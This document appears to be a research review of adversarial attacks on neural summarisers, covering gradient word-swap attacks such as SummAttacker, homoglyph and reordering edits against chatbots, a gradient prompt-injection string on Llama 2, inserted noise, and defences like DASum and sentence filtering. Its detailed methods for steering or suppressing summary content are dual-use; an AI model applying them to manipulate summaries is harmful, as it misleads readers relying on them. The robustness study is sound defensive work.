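Of the six keywords in these three summaries, four have a near-synonym in the edited sentence. Cheng and colleagues noticed part of this pattern. They observe that the inserted words and the target keywords occur together in the training data, and infer that the model has learned the association but fails to decide where to focus. That is a fair description of the invented arrests, but an abstractive summariser is supposed to make substitutions such as "police" for "detectives" or "cops".

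The Yeltsin example is the most convincing of the three. The edited sentence still says that a respiratory infection made him cut short a foreign trip, so the original summary, "yeltsin stays home after illness", is still correct and the new one is wrong. In the other two, the attack removed the subject of the sentence, so no summariser could have recovered North Korea or the Congolese rebels. Three examples are too few to show how common each case is, but they suggest that the 99.8% measures how often an attacker can steer the wording of a summary by rewriting the source, and that the rate of real errors is lower.

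### SummAttacker

Chen and colleagues later designed SummAttacker around BART to use gradients while controlling the meaning of the edit. It works in three steps.

The first step picks a word to attack. When BART's decoder writes token $t$ of the summary, cross-attention gives each input token a weight:

$$a_t = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{q_t K^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $q_t$ is a vector for the decoder's current state, $K$ contains one vector for each input token, and $d$ is the number of dimensions. The softmax function makes the weights positive and add up to 1. SummAttacker selects the word that contains the token with the highest attention score over all decoding steps. It skips the names of people and places to avoid changing facts.

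In the second step, SummAttacker lists possible replacements. BART was trained to repair damaged text, so it can predict words that fit a given position, and SummAttacker keeps the ten most likely. For a word of several tokens, SummAttacker combines the predicted tokens and keeps the ten combinations with the lowest perplexity. It then removes antonyms and very common words such as "the".

In the third step, the attacker calculates the gradient $g$ of $\log P(y \mid x; \theta)$ with respect to the embedding $e(w_i)$ of the selected word. The direction $-g$ is the one that makes the correct summary less probable most quickly. SummAttacker chooses the candidate that lies closest to that direction:

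$$w_i' = \arg\max_{w} \; \cos\big(e(w) - e(w_i), \; -g\big)$$

SummAttacker chooses replacements by a cosine, which measures the direction of the embedding's shift but not its size, so it might favour a word close to the original over a more harmful one further away. Suppose embeddings had only two dimensions, $-g$ pointed along $(1, 0)$, and the attack had selected "rejected" for replacement. Replacing it with "dismissed" shifts the embedding by $(0.2, 0.1)$, and replacing it with "considered" shifts it by $(2, 2)$. The cosines are 0.89 and 0.71, so SummAttacker picks "dismissed". But the usual first-order estimate of the fall in log-probability is the dot product of the shift with $-g$, which is 0.2 for "dismissed" and 2 for "considered". With either measure, the choice is an informed guess, because a gradient is reliable only for small shifts and changing a word can cause a large one.

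### Are the replacements synonyms?

SummAttacker's method doesn't guarantee synonyms, which is how "party" could replace "government" in the Obama example. A language model generates words that fit the context, and "party" fits before "'s economic policies". The filter removes antonyms, but "party" isn't an antonym of "government". In another example, the attack replaces "wildfire" with "bonfire" in a report on evacuations near a ski resort. This edit also changes the story, because people light bonfires on purpose.

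Chen and colleagues had three PhD students rate 100 original and 100 edited samples from 1 to 5 for semantic and grammatical correctness. On Gigaword, the average semantic rating was 4.4 for the originals and 4.1 for the edited texts; on full CNN/DailyMail articles, it was 4.4 and 4.0. The grammar ratings fell by 0.2 on Gigaword and 0.4 on CNN/DailyMail.

These figures show that the edited texts read almost as well as the originals, which is a real improvement on "north detectives is apprehended". They don't show that the two versions mean the same thing. The originals were rated too, so the students were evidently judging whether each text made sense, not how similar it was to another, and a sentence about a bonfire makes sense even if the original was about something else. Chen and colleagues measured similarity with the Universal Sentence Encoder, which gave 0.96 on Gigaword and 0.94 on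 CNN/DailyMail. Such high scores are to be expected when at least 95% of the text is unchanged.

### How much the summaries changed

On Gigaword, where SummAttacker changed a single word, the ROUGE-1 of a summariser called SSTIA fell by 4.01 points to 36.55 on a scale of 0 to 100, a loss of about a tenth. On CNN/DailyMail, where the attack could change 5% of the tokens, another model, R3F, lost 7.33 points of average ROUGE, or about a fifth. Both models were trained with methods intended to improve text generation, and R3F was specifically meant to be robust.

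Chen and colleagues conclude that summarisers are more vulnerable on short documents. The fall was larger on long documents, but the attack could change more words in them, around 35 in a CNN/DailyMail article of about 700, and the fall per changed word was much smaller. They suggest that a summariser depends more on each word in a short document, and can draw on other parts of a long article when one word is odd. This is plausible, but the comparison is rough because the two drops come from different models and different averages.

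Some of the drops in ROUGE also come from changes that did no harm. In one example, a spokesman said that the Philippine president, Fidel Ramos, might need heart surgery, and the attack changed "spokesman" to "spokesperson". SSTIA's summary went from "philippine president may need heart surgery" to "ramos may need heart surgery". Chen and colleagues present this as damage because the summary no longer gives his office. A reader might want that detail, but the summary is still correct. Its ROUGE-1 score against the reference, "philippine president hospitalized may need heart surgery", still falls from 0.92 to 0.67.

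The bonfire example is more mixed. In SSTIA's new summary, winds were pushing a "bonfire closer to california ski resort". "Bonfire" is faithful to the edited report, but "California" is an extrinsic error because the report doesn't name the state. It is also false, since the reference summary places the fire in Idaho.

### Rare words and hidden states

To find out why the replacements worked, Chen and colleagues examined 50 cases in which the summary had become worse. They found that the replacement words were on average four times less frequent than the words they replaced. Their explanation is that the model handles rare words poorly. But they examined only successful attacks, so SummAttacker's harmless replacements may have been just as rare, in which case rarity would not explain the damage.

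They also found that when a summary contains an unexpected word, that word often occurs together with the replacement word. In the Obama example, "party" appears with "gop" six times as often as "government" does, which would explain why the summary mentions Republicans. This matches what Cheng and colleagues saw with an older model and a different attack, where "detectives" and "cops" led the model to add "police" and sometimes an arrest. Together, the two studies make a reasonable case that a replacement word can cause the summary to include words that often occur with it, whether or not the document supports them.

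The other analysis concerns hidden states, the vectors that a model passes from one layer to the next. For 20 documents, Chen and colleagues measured the distance between BART's decoder states on the original input and on the attacked input. The average distance grew from 1.8 in the first decoder layer to 2.5 in the last. They connect this increase to the way an early wrong word affects the words after it.

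This measurement is weak evidence of error accumulation because it compares layers, while errors accumulate from one summary token to the next. The distance could also grow because vectors in later layers are longer, even if the states are no further apart relative to their size. Plotting the distance by token position would test the accumulation idea better.

### Training against the attack

These analyses led to a defence called DASum, which trains BART on four objectives at once. The first is ordinary training on documents and their summaries. The second trains the model to produce the original summaries from documents edited by SummAttacker. Chen and colleagues also mixed natural spelling errors into the documents.

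The third objective disturbs the decoder. Alongside the correct preceding words of teacher forcing, DASum gives it a blurred version of each word, which is the average of all word embeddings weighted by the probabilities that the decoder assigned to them. At a randomly chosen layer, it then mixes the hidden states $h$ from the correct words with the states $\hat{h}$ from the blurred ones:

$$\tilde{h} = 0.7\,h + 0.3\,\hat{h}$$

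This trains the decoder to continue from a slightly wrong beginning. The fourth objective penalises the model when its predictions on the disturbed versions differ from those on the original.

The table shows scores on attacked documents. ProphetNet is another pre-trained summariser, and the QuestEval metric checks whether questions have the same answers in the summary and the source.

| Model | Gigaword ROUGE-1 | Gigaword QuestEval | CNN/DailyMail ROUGE-1 | CNN/DailyMail QuestEval |
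|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 35.23 | 22.37 | 36.45 | 19.76 |
| ProphetNet | 35.56 | 23.62 | 36.98 | 19.85 |
| R3F | 35.69 | 23.42 | 37.28 | 20.01 |
| SSTIA | 36.55 | 23.76 | 37.49 | 20.21 |
| DASum | 38.15 | 28.17 | 42.17 | 27.14 |

DASum scores 2.92 ROUGE-1 points higher than BART on Gigaword and 5.72 points higher on CNN/DailyMail. The distance between hidden states in its last layer is 1.9, compared with 2.5 for BART. But DASum was trained on SummAttacker's output and the other models were not, so its advantage in the table partly reflects training on the same kind of attack used in the test. The spelling-error test, where DASum also did best, has the same weakness.

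Chen and colleagues tried to separate the effects of the three training objectives by removing one at a time. Removing the attacked documents as training examples lowered ROUGE-1 on Gigaword the most, from 38.15 to 36.71, barely above SSTIA's score. Removing the blurred words lowered it by 0.79 points, and removing the penalty on differing predictions lowered it by 0.94. The model trained without attacked examples still encountered attacked documents, because the penalty compares predictions on original and attacked documents. Testing against a different attack would better show how much of the gain is general robustness.

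Pairing edited documents with unedited summaries also causes a problem when the replacement is not a true synonym. The old summary is then wrong, so if an edit turns a government into a party, training teaches DASum to write about the government anyway. On the bonfire report, DASum kept its original summary, "winds push wildfire closer to sun valley ski area". A sensible reader might also conclude that a fire threatening hundreds of homes was a wildfire, despite the word "bonfire" in the document. But a model that learns to overlook single changed words could overlook one that matters, such as "accepted" in place of "rejected".

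### Gradient attacks on newer models

Both attacks targeted models that newer ones have since replaced. Cheng and colleagues attacked an LSTM, and Chen and colleagues attacked BART and its contemporaries. As of October 2026, there appears to be no gradient-based attack published in 2025 or 2026 that aims to distort the content of a language model's summaries. The closest recent work either uses gradients for defence or attacks models on a different task.

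*AdvSumm* (2025) is an example of defence. It deals with cases where a small change, such as a different name, makes a summary biased or unfaithful. It trains an encoder-decoder summariser on deliberately disturbed vectors, but it disturbs the encoder's output and never returns to real words. In simplified form, with $E(x)$ for the encoder's output, the training problem is

$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon} \; -\log P(y \mid E(x) + \delta; \theta)$$

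The inner part searches for the most harmful shift within a set distance, and the outer part trains the model to write the correct summary despite that shift. This avoids the projection problem that Cheng and colleagues faced. However, the shifted vectors may not correspond to any document an attacker could write, so robustness to them is only indirect evidence of robustness to edited text.

The most relevant evidence on current language models is about answering questions from a supplied text. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, edited the user's question and left the text unchanged. One of their attacks has almost the same structure as SummAttacker. The language model BERT proposes replacement words, and a sentence encoder removes those that change the question's meaning too much. The attack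 then uses the gradient to rank the rest, favouring words that make the answer "Unable to answer" more probable. Afterwards, another language model checks whether the original and edited questions imply each other. An attack counts as successful only if the edited question passes this check and a previously faithful answer becomes unfaithful.

This attack succeeded in 0% to 27% of cases, depending on the question set and on which of five Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, it targeted. On one question set, the success rate never exceeded 7%. The edited questions also read badly, with perplexities from 57 to more than 13,000. A different attack used a language model to rephrase the whole question, and required the target model's output probabilities but not its gradients. It succeeded in 15% to 61% of cases and generally produced more natural questions.

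These rates are far below Seq2Sick's 84–86%, probably in part because of the strict check on meaning, which "North detectives is apprehended its fourth winter" would not pass. The models and the task also differed, and Sharma and colleagues steered every question towards the same refusal, which may have limited what the search could find. An attacker also has many more words to choose from when editing a document than when editing a question.

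Gradient-based attacks do work on a language model's summaries when the attacker does not try to preserve meaning. In *Automatic and Universal Prompt Injection Attacks against Large Language Models*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024) used gradients to build a 150-token string, which they attached to the input of Llama 2. When the task was summarising Gigaword sentences, the model produced the attacker's chosen content in 32% to 68% of cases, depending on the attacker's goal.

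## Edits made without access to the model

Black-box attacks are cruder than Seq2Sick or SummAttacker, but they also work on commercial chatbots, and many require only a text editor.

### Eleven edits to the opening sentences

Thota and Nilizadeh gave each summariser two or three related documents at once and edited only the first two or three sentences of the first document, to exploit lead bias. The documents were news articles from the Multi-News dataset and scientific abstracts from Multi-XScience. They tested fine-tuned versions of BART, T5 and PEGASUS, along with the chatbots GPT-3.5, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.0 Pro.

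In one attack, the attacker chooses which words to edit using TF-IDF, a score that is high for words that are frequent in one document but rare in the rest of the collection. The attacker keeps only the high-scoring words that also occur in the model's summary of the unedited text. This requires seeing that one summary, but nothing from inside the model.

One example sentence was "Anissa Weier is brought into court for a hearing last month". Character-level edits inserted a letter ("Weiier"), deleted one ("Weir"), swapped two ("Wieer") or replaced one with a homoglyph, a character from another alphabet that looks almost the same. Word-level edits deleted a word such as "court", substituted a synonym, or replaced several letters of a word with homoglyphs. Sentence-level edits paraphrased the sentence, wrote it in homoglyphs, or moved a sentence from the top of the document to the bottom. The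 last edit moved the whole first document to the end of the input.

The table shows the percentage of Multi-News inputs for which the summary still included the lead sentences. (It follows the paper's own table, because the paper's text attaches BART's three sentence-level figures to different edits.)

| Edit | BART | T5 | PEGASUS | GPT-3.5 | Claude Sonnet | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
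| None | 87.4 | 82.6 | 82.7 | 92.7 | 91.45 | 94.93 |
| Character insertion | 18.8 | 23.9 | 25.7 | 91.36 | 90.37 | 93.14 |
| Character deletion | 17.43 | 20.51 | 24.37 | 92.13 | 91.45 | 92.9 |
| Character swap | 26.7 | 25.89 | 27.23 | 91.5 | 91.23 | 92.8 |
| Character homoglyphs | 14.4 | 18.77 | 19.55 | 80.9 | 87.2 | 82.89 |
| Word deletion | 23.2 | 26.51 | 22.08 | 78.49 | 80.11 | 76.03 |
| Synonyms | 36.24 | 43.55 | 38.61 | 87.34 | 90.23 | 89.25 |
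| Word homoglyphs | 16.33 | 17.73 | 18.2 | 36.6 | 64.71 | 32.9 |
| Sentence homoglyphs | 11.63 | 18.1 | 17.3 | 37.32 | 67.49 | 28.76 |
| Sentence paraphrase | 13.77 | 26.55 | 24.53 | 83.5 | 87.9 | 75.83 |
| Sentence moved to end | 20.2 | 15.41 | 12.1 | 28.71 | 34.62 | 16.4 |
| Document moved to end | 10.92 | 9.24 | 14.56 | 21.73 | 19.02 | 11.93 |

After every edit, fewer than half of the fine-tuned models' summaries included the lead sentences. Ordinary typos had little effect on the chatbots. GPT-3.5's inclusion rate fell from 92.7% to 91.36% after character insertion, a drop small enough to be chance even with 2,000 inputs. The chatbots' training text probably contained far more misspellings than the copy-edited news and abstracts used to fine-tune the other models. But writing whole words in homoglyphs cut GPT-3.5's rate to 36.6%, and moving text to the end cut it further.

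The results on scientific abstracts were broadly similar, although word homoglyphs had less effect on GPT-3.5 there, with a fall from 90.2% to 57.92%.

### Why look-alike letters work

A computer stores each character as a number. The Latin letter "a" is number 97 in Unicode, and the Cyrillic letter that looks identical is number 1072. Swapping one for the other changes the summariser's input without changing the word a human reader sees.

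Replacing a letter with a homoglyph, a character that looks the same, changes how a tokeniser splits the text into entries from a fixed vocabulary. A common word like "save" is usually a single token. If its "a" is Cyrillic, no vocabulary entry matches the whole word, so the tokeniser splits it into smaller pieces, such as "s", the Cyrillic letter and "ve". Depending on the tokeniser, the Cyrillic letter becomes a rare token, a pair of bytes or a general marker for unknown characters. *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* (2021), which uses homoglyphs as secret triggers, describes the result as a sequence of unrecognisable tokens. The model learned the vectors for these pieces from other contexts, so they carry little of the meaning of "save".

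This also suggests why whole-word homoglyphs did so much more damage to the chatbots than single-letter ones. When one letter is replaced, most of a long word survives in familiar pieces. In Thota and Nilizadeh's whole-word example, every different letter of "Weier" has a look-alike, including a Greek epsilon for "e" and an iota for "i", so almost no familiar pieces remain. Invisible characters work similarly. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) inserts Unicode control characters between visible letters, which splits the word into many tokens without changing how it looks.

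*Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that popular language models often recognise a homoglyph and replace it with the original character. But most of them could not identify a particular look-alike of the digit 7 that people read easily. An attacker can find such characters by asking the model to identify candidates, then use the ones it gets wrong.

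A developer can undo much of this attack by converting look-alike characters to ordinary letters before the text reaches the model. This needs some care, since a document may contain genuine Greek or Russian words. No similar filter exists for paraphrasing or reordering, because these edits leave nothing abnormal in the text.

### What a missing sentence shows

Replacing one letter in "save" with a homoglyph (a look-alike character) was enough to make the summariser drop the request that residents shower in pairs from its summary of the World Cup report. An attacker who wanted to hide the request would have succeeded, but this doesn't show that the summariser generally writes bad summaries of edited text, because other sentences may cover the same news.

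The ROUGE scores suggest that omitting a sentence harms some summaries more than others. Paraphrasing made BART omit lead sentences slightly more often than character deletion did, but ROUGE-1 fell from 0.325 to 0.24 with paraphrasing and to 0.172 with character deletion. Synonyms lowered ROUGE-1 the least in all three fine-tuned models on both collections. Some of the edits also changed the source's content. Deleting "court" removes information, "Weir" is a different surname, and the printed synonym example replaces "a hearing" with "a listening", which no longer refers to a court hearing.

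These results also depend on the undefined rule for when a sentence counts as present. GPT-3.5 normally rewrites what it summarises, so an inclusion rate of 92.7% suggests that the rule accepted more than exact copies. A rule that allows small spelling differences would explain why typos had almost no effect on the chatbots' scores, but it could still miss a sentence whose homoglyphs a chatbot had turned back into ordinary letters. Converting both texts to ordinary letters before comparing them would show how much of the fall to 36.6% came from sentences actually being left out.

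BART's result for paraphrases raises a similar doubt. The paraphrase "Last month, Anissa Weier was taken to court for a hearing" is an ordinary news sentence in the usual place. A model with a strong lead bias should use it about as often as it uses the original, yet the inclusion rate fell from 87.4% to 13.77%. Many of the other paraphrases may have been worse, or the program may have missed sentences that BART had used in a different form.

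Moving the first document to the end tests how much position matters, since every word stays the same and another document takes the favoured position. This edit produced the lowest inclusion rate in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and collection. That is good evidence that position matters, but little evidence about resistance to hostile wording. The edit also doesn't fit the fake-news scenario well, because someone who plants an article usually can't decide where a fact-checking service places it among the others. But they can put the false claim at the end of their own article. Against GPT-3.5, moving a sentence to the end of the article worked better than writing it in homoglyphs.

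Thota and Nilizadeh also report ROUGE-1 for only those summaries that kept the edited lead sentences, but these scores should not be used as evidence. In all 66 combinations of model, collection and edit, the score is exactly 0.03 below the overall score for character and word edits, and exactly 0.12 below it for sentence and document edits. Averages over different sets of summaries would not differ by such constant amounts. One of the scores is zero, which would mean that T5's summaries shared no words with the comparison texts, even common ones such as "the". These problems don't invalidate the inclusion rates, but they are a good reason to want an independent replication before relying on the exact rates.

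### Paraphrasing the most important sentences

An attacker can use lead bias to guess which sentences matter. Li and Liu (2023), in *Summarization Attack via Paraphrasing (Student Abstract)*, instead measured each sentence's importance by deleting it, summarising the rest of the article, and recording how far ROUGE fell. They then used a paraphrasing model to rewrite the most important sentences, changing up to 20% of an article's sentences, with a maximum of five. Ranking the sentences of a 20-sentence article takes 21 summaries, one for the full article and one for each deletion, which is practical with any public summarisation service.

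They attacked PEGASUS on 1,000 XSum articles and compared paraphrasing the chosen sentences with deleting them and with translating them into German and back. They also tried choosing the sentences by TF-IDF or by TextRank, an algorithm that favours sentences similar to many others in the document. Each cell gives the fall in ROUGE points.

| How the attacker chose sentences | Translation and back | Deletion | Paraphrase |
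|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 10.3 | 13.2 | 13.3 |
| TextRank | 11.3 | 12.9 | 12.0 |
| PEGASUS summaries | 14.3 | 17.8 | 18.4 |

The choice of sentences mattered more than whether they were paraphrased or deleted. Using PEGASUS to rank the sentences added about five points to the effect of paraphrasing, whereas paraphrasing those sentences instead of deleting them added only 0.6. Li and Liu conclude that their method, which combines ranking and paraphrasing, performed best, and it did produce the largest fall, 18.4.

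Paraphrasing did as much damage as deletion, which is surprising because a good paraphrase keeps the information that a deletion removes. One explanation is that PEGASUS depends on particular wording and fails to use the same facts when they are expressed differently. The paraphrases might also have lost some of the facts. The only check on meaning was a comparison of word vectors, which gave an average similarity of 72.8, and no human judged whether the original summary was still correct. A third possibility is that PEGASUS used the new wording and wrote a correct summary that shared fewer words with the reference.

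The result is harder to interpret because Li and Liu took their articles from XSum's training set, and the PEGASUS model they attacked had probably been trained on the same articles and summaries. If it had partly memorised them, its starting score would have been unusually high, and almost any change to an important sentence could have lowered it. A test on unseen articles, with people checking the paraphrases, would show whether memorisation explains the result.

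The experiment is still useful for judging what counts as a small edit. Li and Liu rejected deletion as an attack because an article without its topic sentences would mislead human readers too. Paraphrasing avoids this problem only if the paraphrases are accurate.

### Rewording and current language models

GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and the early Claude Sonnet are several generations old as of October 2026, so their inclusion rates are historical. Newer tests mostly use different measures, and many change the text at random instead of searching for the most harmful edits. These random tests measure how ordinary noise affects a model, and a determined attacker could do more damage.

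A language model can also produce different summaries of an unedited document, because it usually picks each token partly at random. In *Reexamining zero-shot summarization*, Bhatnagar, Bindal and colleagues (2026) asked three small models for 100 summaries of each document, always with the same instructions. They scored the summaries with BERTScore, which compares words through their vectors, so it gives credit for synonyms. For one news article, Llama's summaries scored from 0.41 to 0.71 against the reference.

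Factual scores, measured with AlignScore, varied even more. AlignScore estimates from 0 to 1 how well the document supports the summary. For one article, the best and worst of Gemma 3's 100 summaries differed by 0.994. Some of that spread may come from errors in AlignScore. Even so, a researcher who summarised this article once, added a typo and summarised it again could see a large change in score that the typo didn't cause. To measure the effect of an edit on one document, a researcher should generate many summaries of each version, or turn off the random choice of tokens. Averaging over thousands of documents also reduces random variation, so this variation can't explain falls as large as GPT-3.5's under homoglyphs.

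In *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested summarisers on articles they had edited by scrambling letters and deleting some words, by replacing words with synonyms, or by having a model paraphrase the text. The most modern summariser was Mistral 7B, which they fine-tuned on medical papers with three different methods for improving robustness. Depending on the method, it lost 8% to 9% of its ROUGE-L score under typos and deletions, about 6% under synonyms, and 9% to 24% under paraphrase. These losses are much smaller than those of the fine-tuned models in Thota and Nilizadeh's experiment, where BART's ROUGE-1 fell by about half after character deletion. But all three versions of Mistral were trained for robustness, and the typos were in random words instead of the important ones, so the comparison doesn't show that newer models are inherently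 more robust.

The same experiment shows that summaries can change a lot while their score barely falls. When BART summarised paraphrased news articles after one kind of robustness training, the edit distance between its old and new summaries was 88% of their length in words, but ROUGE-L against the human reference fell by less than 2%. Conversely, Li and colleagues found a large fall in ROUGE for a T5 model whose summaries had stayed close in meaning, and they warn that valid rewording may account for part of such a fall.

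Larger models are also vulnerable to such edits on other tasks. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that commercial frontier models lose about as much accuracy on edited benchmark questions as models with public weights. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) simulates realistic typing mistakes using the keyboard layouts of several languages. Both small and large models performed noticeably worse with these mistakes, and training models to follow instructions may have made them more vulnerable. These losses may not carry over to summaries, because a long document, unlike a short question, often repeats its main facts.

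Document order also still affects summaries. Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 40 sets of three news articles about abortion, one supportive of abortion rights, one neutral and one opposed. Gemini wrote a neutral overview of each set for each of the six possible orders. The overview was closer in meaning to whichever article came first, with BERTScores 0.021 to 0.038 higher than for the same kind of article in a later position. The effect was modest, and neither ROUGE-L nor a measure of factual consistency showed a significant difference. Gemini was told to represent all sides fairly, which may have weakened the effect.

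Document order can also affect accuracy. Wan, Vig and colleagues (2024), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, moved the most important documents to the beginning, middle or end of the input and had GPT-4o summarise each version. Faithfulness, scored out of 100, differed from the original order's score by at most 3.2 points on Multi-News and 8.0 on Multi-XScience. In the same collections, moving one document removed its lead sentences from most of the older chatbots' summaries. Although the models and inputs differ, this suggests that order affects which facts a summary includes more than whether its statements are accurate.

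Lead bias is a less reliable guide for very long inputs. On sets of 100 documents totalling about 88,000 words, Wan and colleagues measured a faithfulness of 62.7 with the important documents first and 84.6 with them last. They suggest that the model concentrates on the end of very long inputs. They also found that GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge of faithfulness changed with the order of the documents. They scored the summaries with a smaller checking model that was cheaper to run and almost as accurate, comparing each summary sentence with one document at a time.

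Information in the middle of a long document is often the least likely to reach the summary. *Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization* (2025) examined where models find evidence when they summarise long documents in answer to a question. All the untuned models neglected the middle, while the human reference summaries generally drew evenly on the whole document. Training on documents with their parts shuffled could reduce this bias, but it made the citations and evidence worse. A writer who wants the summary of a long report to omit an awkward finding may therefore only need to state the finding plainly and accurately in the middle.

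## Irrelevant text added to the document

An attacker can also add new sentences to a document without changing the existing ones. This is usually a fair edit if the new text is unimportant. Human readers routinely handle such additions, such as when they skip the adverts in a news article.

### Sports sentences in political news

Fan, Yu and Wang (2018), in *Robust Neural Abstractive Summarization Systems and Evaluation against Adversarial Information*, tested whether summarisers can ignore irrelevant text. They took 5,000 CNN/DailyMail news articles and inserted one to four sentences from sports articles at random places in each. They also inserted sentences from arts, sports or technology articles into 5,000 New York Times articles about government. They did not insert text directly before a sentence with a pronoun among its first five words, so that "he" would not seem to refer to an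 athlete.

The paper argues that a summariser that understood the main people and events would ignore the added sentences. It compares its own model with two existing ones, a standard sequence-to-sequence model and the pointer-generator, which can copy words from the article. The new model first writes a short list of who did what to whom, then writes the summary from both the article and the list.

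Fan and colleagues scored each summary against a human reference with ROUGE-L and METEOR, which also credits synonyms and different forms of a word. Their model scored higher than the other two on the edited articles, and its scores fell less as more sentences were added. On intact New York Times articles, the pointer-generator scored slightly higher in ROUGE-L (38.85 against 38.47), so their model's lead after the insertions probably reflects robustness and not just a better starting score.

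These scores don't measure how often off-topic material reached the summaries. Fan and colleagues warn that ROUGE and METEOR favour recall, so a summary that covers the main story and adds a stray fact about baseball loses few points, even though such details can badly confuse a reader. Counting the summaries that include material from an inserted sentence would measure this directly.

The paper's printed example is an article about the resignation of Canada's defence minister, David Collenette, with inserted sentences about the baseball players Joe DiMaggio and Ted Williams. The standard model summarised only the baseball sentences. The pointer-generator mixed the two stories, calling Williams the "greatest living hitter" and adding that "he will be replaced by human resources minister, Doug Young". The new model reported the resignation correctly.

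However, two of the three inserted sentences were at the very top of this article, where a summariser with a strong lead bias would probably have used them whatever they were about. Fan and colleagues group their scores by the number of inserted sentences, not by position, so it is unclear how much of the damage came from lead bias and how much from failing to notice the change of topic.

### Random noise as a baseline

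In *Improving the Robustness of Summarization Models by Detecting and Removing Input Noise*, Krishna, Zhao and colleagues (2022) studied text that gets into documents by accident, such as adverts extracted along with an article. Their results are a useful baseline for attacks, because a carefully chosen insertion should do more damage than a random one of the same length.

One study inserted lines of Python code, emoji, web addresses or random sentences from web pages between the sentences of a document. This noise made up 5%, 10%, 25% or 50% of the resulting document's tokens. The study tested PEGASUS models with 50, 200 and 500 million parameters on XSum, CNN/DailyMail, SAMSum (chat conversations) and Reddit TIFU (informal stories from Reddit).

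A summariser accepts a limited number of tokens, so added text can push the end of a document past the limit. To avoid this, Krishna and colleagues used only documents that filled at most half of the available space, which left only about a quarter of the CNN/DailyMail test articles. Their scores therefore measure the effect of the added text itself. An attacker would have no reason to avoid the limit and could add enough text to cut off the end of a long report.

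The table shows how many ROUGE-1 points each model lost with 50% noise.

| Collection | Code, 50M | Code, 200M | Code, 500M | Sentences, 50M | Sentences, 200M | Sentences, 500M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | 11.8 | 8.3 | 1.4 | 11.0 | 10.5 | 6.3 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 7.8 | 7.2 | 4.0 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| SAMSum | 5.8 | 3.4 | 3.3 | 10.8 | 8.9 | 11.3 |
| Reddit TIFU | 6.1 | 8.0 | 7.1 | 2.9 | 4.7 | 6.0 |

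On average, emoji and web addresses did less damage than code and sentences. Krishna and colleagues suspect this is because the training documents already contained some emoji and web addresses.

Larger models were not consistently more robust. On XSum, added code affected the largest model much less than the smallest, but on Reddit stories, random sentences lowered the largest model's score by twice as much. On SAMSum, random sentences lowered the scores of all three sizes by about ten points. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small differences between sizes may be due to chance. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) reports a clearer trend, in which stray instructions in a reference text distracted larger language models more than smaller ones.

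### Stock summaries

Noise sometimes made the summariser produce summaries that had nothing to do with the document. When Krishna and colleagues added 50% code to XSum validation articles, the 200-million-parameter model produced a single full stop as its summary 145 times, compared with once on the intact articles. It wrote "A chronology of key events:" 108 times, up from zero, and "All images are copyrighted." 62 times, up from seven.

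The sentence about images came from the training data, where it was the reference summary for 39 articles. Krishna and colleagues suggest that when the input is noisy, the model can disregard it and output text that was common in training. The probability of each token would then depend mostly on the summary so far and very little on the document $x$.

A summariser can also produce a stock summary when no text has been inserted. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) found that a model trained on BBC articles often produced the same sentence about images when it summarised CNN articles. The models trained on CNN/DailyMail and SAMSum did not do this under noise, so the behaviour seems to depend on the training data. A stock summary would omit what an attacker wanted left out, but a reader would notice at once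 that something had gone wrong.

### Corrupted encoder or distracted decoder

Inserted text can harm a summary in two ways. It can corrupt the encoder's vectors for the original words through self-attention. It can also interfere with the decoder, because cross-attention gives some weight to the vectors of the inserted text itself.

Krishna and colleagues separated these causes with an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to find out what it contributes. They encoded the noisy document as usual, then deleted the noise tokens' vectors before passing the rest to the decoder. The decoder could no longer attend to the noise, so any remaining loss had to come from corruption of the original words' vectors. If a model scored 40 on intact documents, 30 on noisy ones and 34 in the ablation, corruption would account for six points of the loss and distraction for four.

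Deleting the noise vectors improved the summaries in most cases, especially on XSum and SAMSum, which suggests that both causes usually contribute. On CNN/DailyMail it didn't help with any type of noise, so the loss there seems to come from corruption alone. On Reddit stories with added web addresses or random sentences, it made the summaries worse, possibly because the noise vectors contained useful information from the words around them. If so, the ablation doesn't separate the two causes cleanly.

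The result also means that a defence which detects noise from the encoder's vectors should remove that noise from the text and run the encoder again. Deleting the bad vectors and keeping the others isn't enough.

### Filtering out unfamiliar sentences

Krishna and colleagues built such a filter by adapting a score that Ren and colleagues had designed for whole documents. For each sentence, the filter averages the encoder's final vectors to get a single vector $z$. It then compares $z$ with two sets of sentences, one from the summariser's training documents and one from general web pages:

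$$S(z) = (z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu) - (z-\mu_0)^{\top}\Sigma_0^{-1}(z-\mu_0)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average vector of the training sentences and $\Sigma$ describes how their vectors vary, while $\mu_0$ and $\Sigma_0$ are the same quantities for the web sentences. Each term is a squared Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the normal spread of the vectors. A positive score means the sentence is further from the training data than from web text in general.

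Suppose the vectors had only one dimension, the training sentences had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the web sentences had a mean of 2 and a variance of 4. A sentence at 0.5 would score $0.25 - 0.56 = -0.31$, so it looks like training data. A sentence at 3 would score $9 - 0.25 = 8.75$, so it looks unlike training data.

The filter deletes every sentence that scores above a threshold, which Krishna and colleagues set at the 99th percentile of scores in clean documents. This requires no examples of noise, and the filter deletes only about 1% of the sentences in a clean document. They also tried a threshold of zero, but this sometimes made summaries worse by removing useful sentences. Precision, the share of deleted text that was noise, mattered more than catching every piece. Below a precision of about 0.7, filtering usually lowered summary quality even when it removed nearly all the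 noise.

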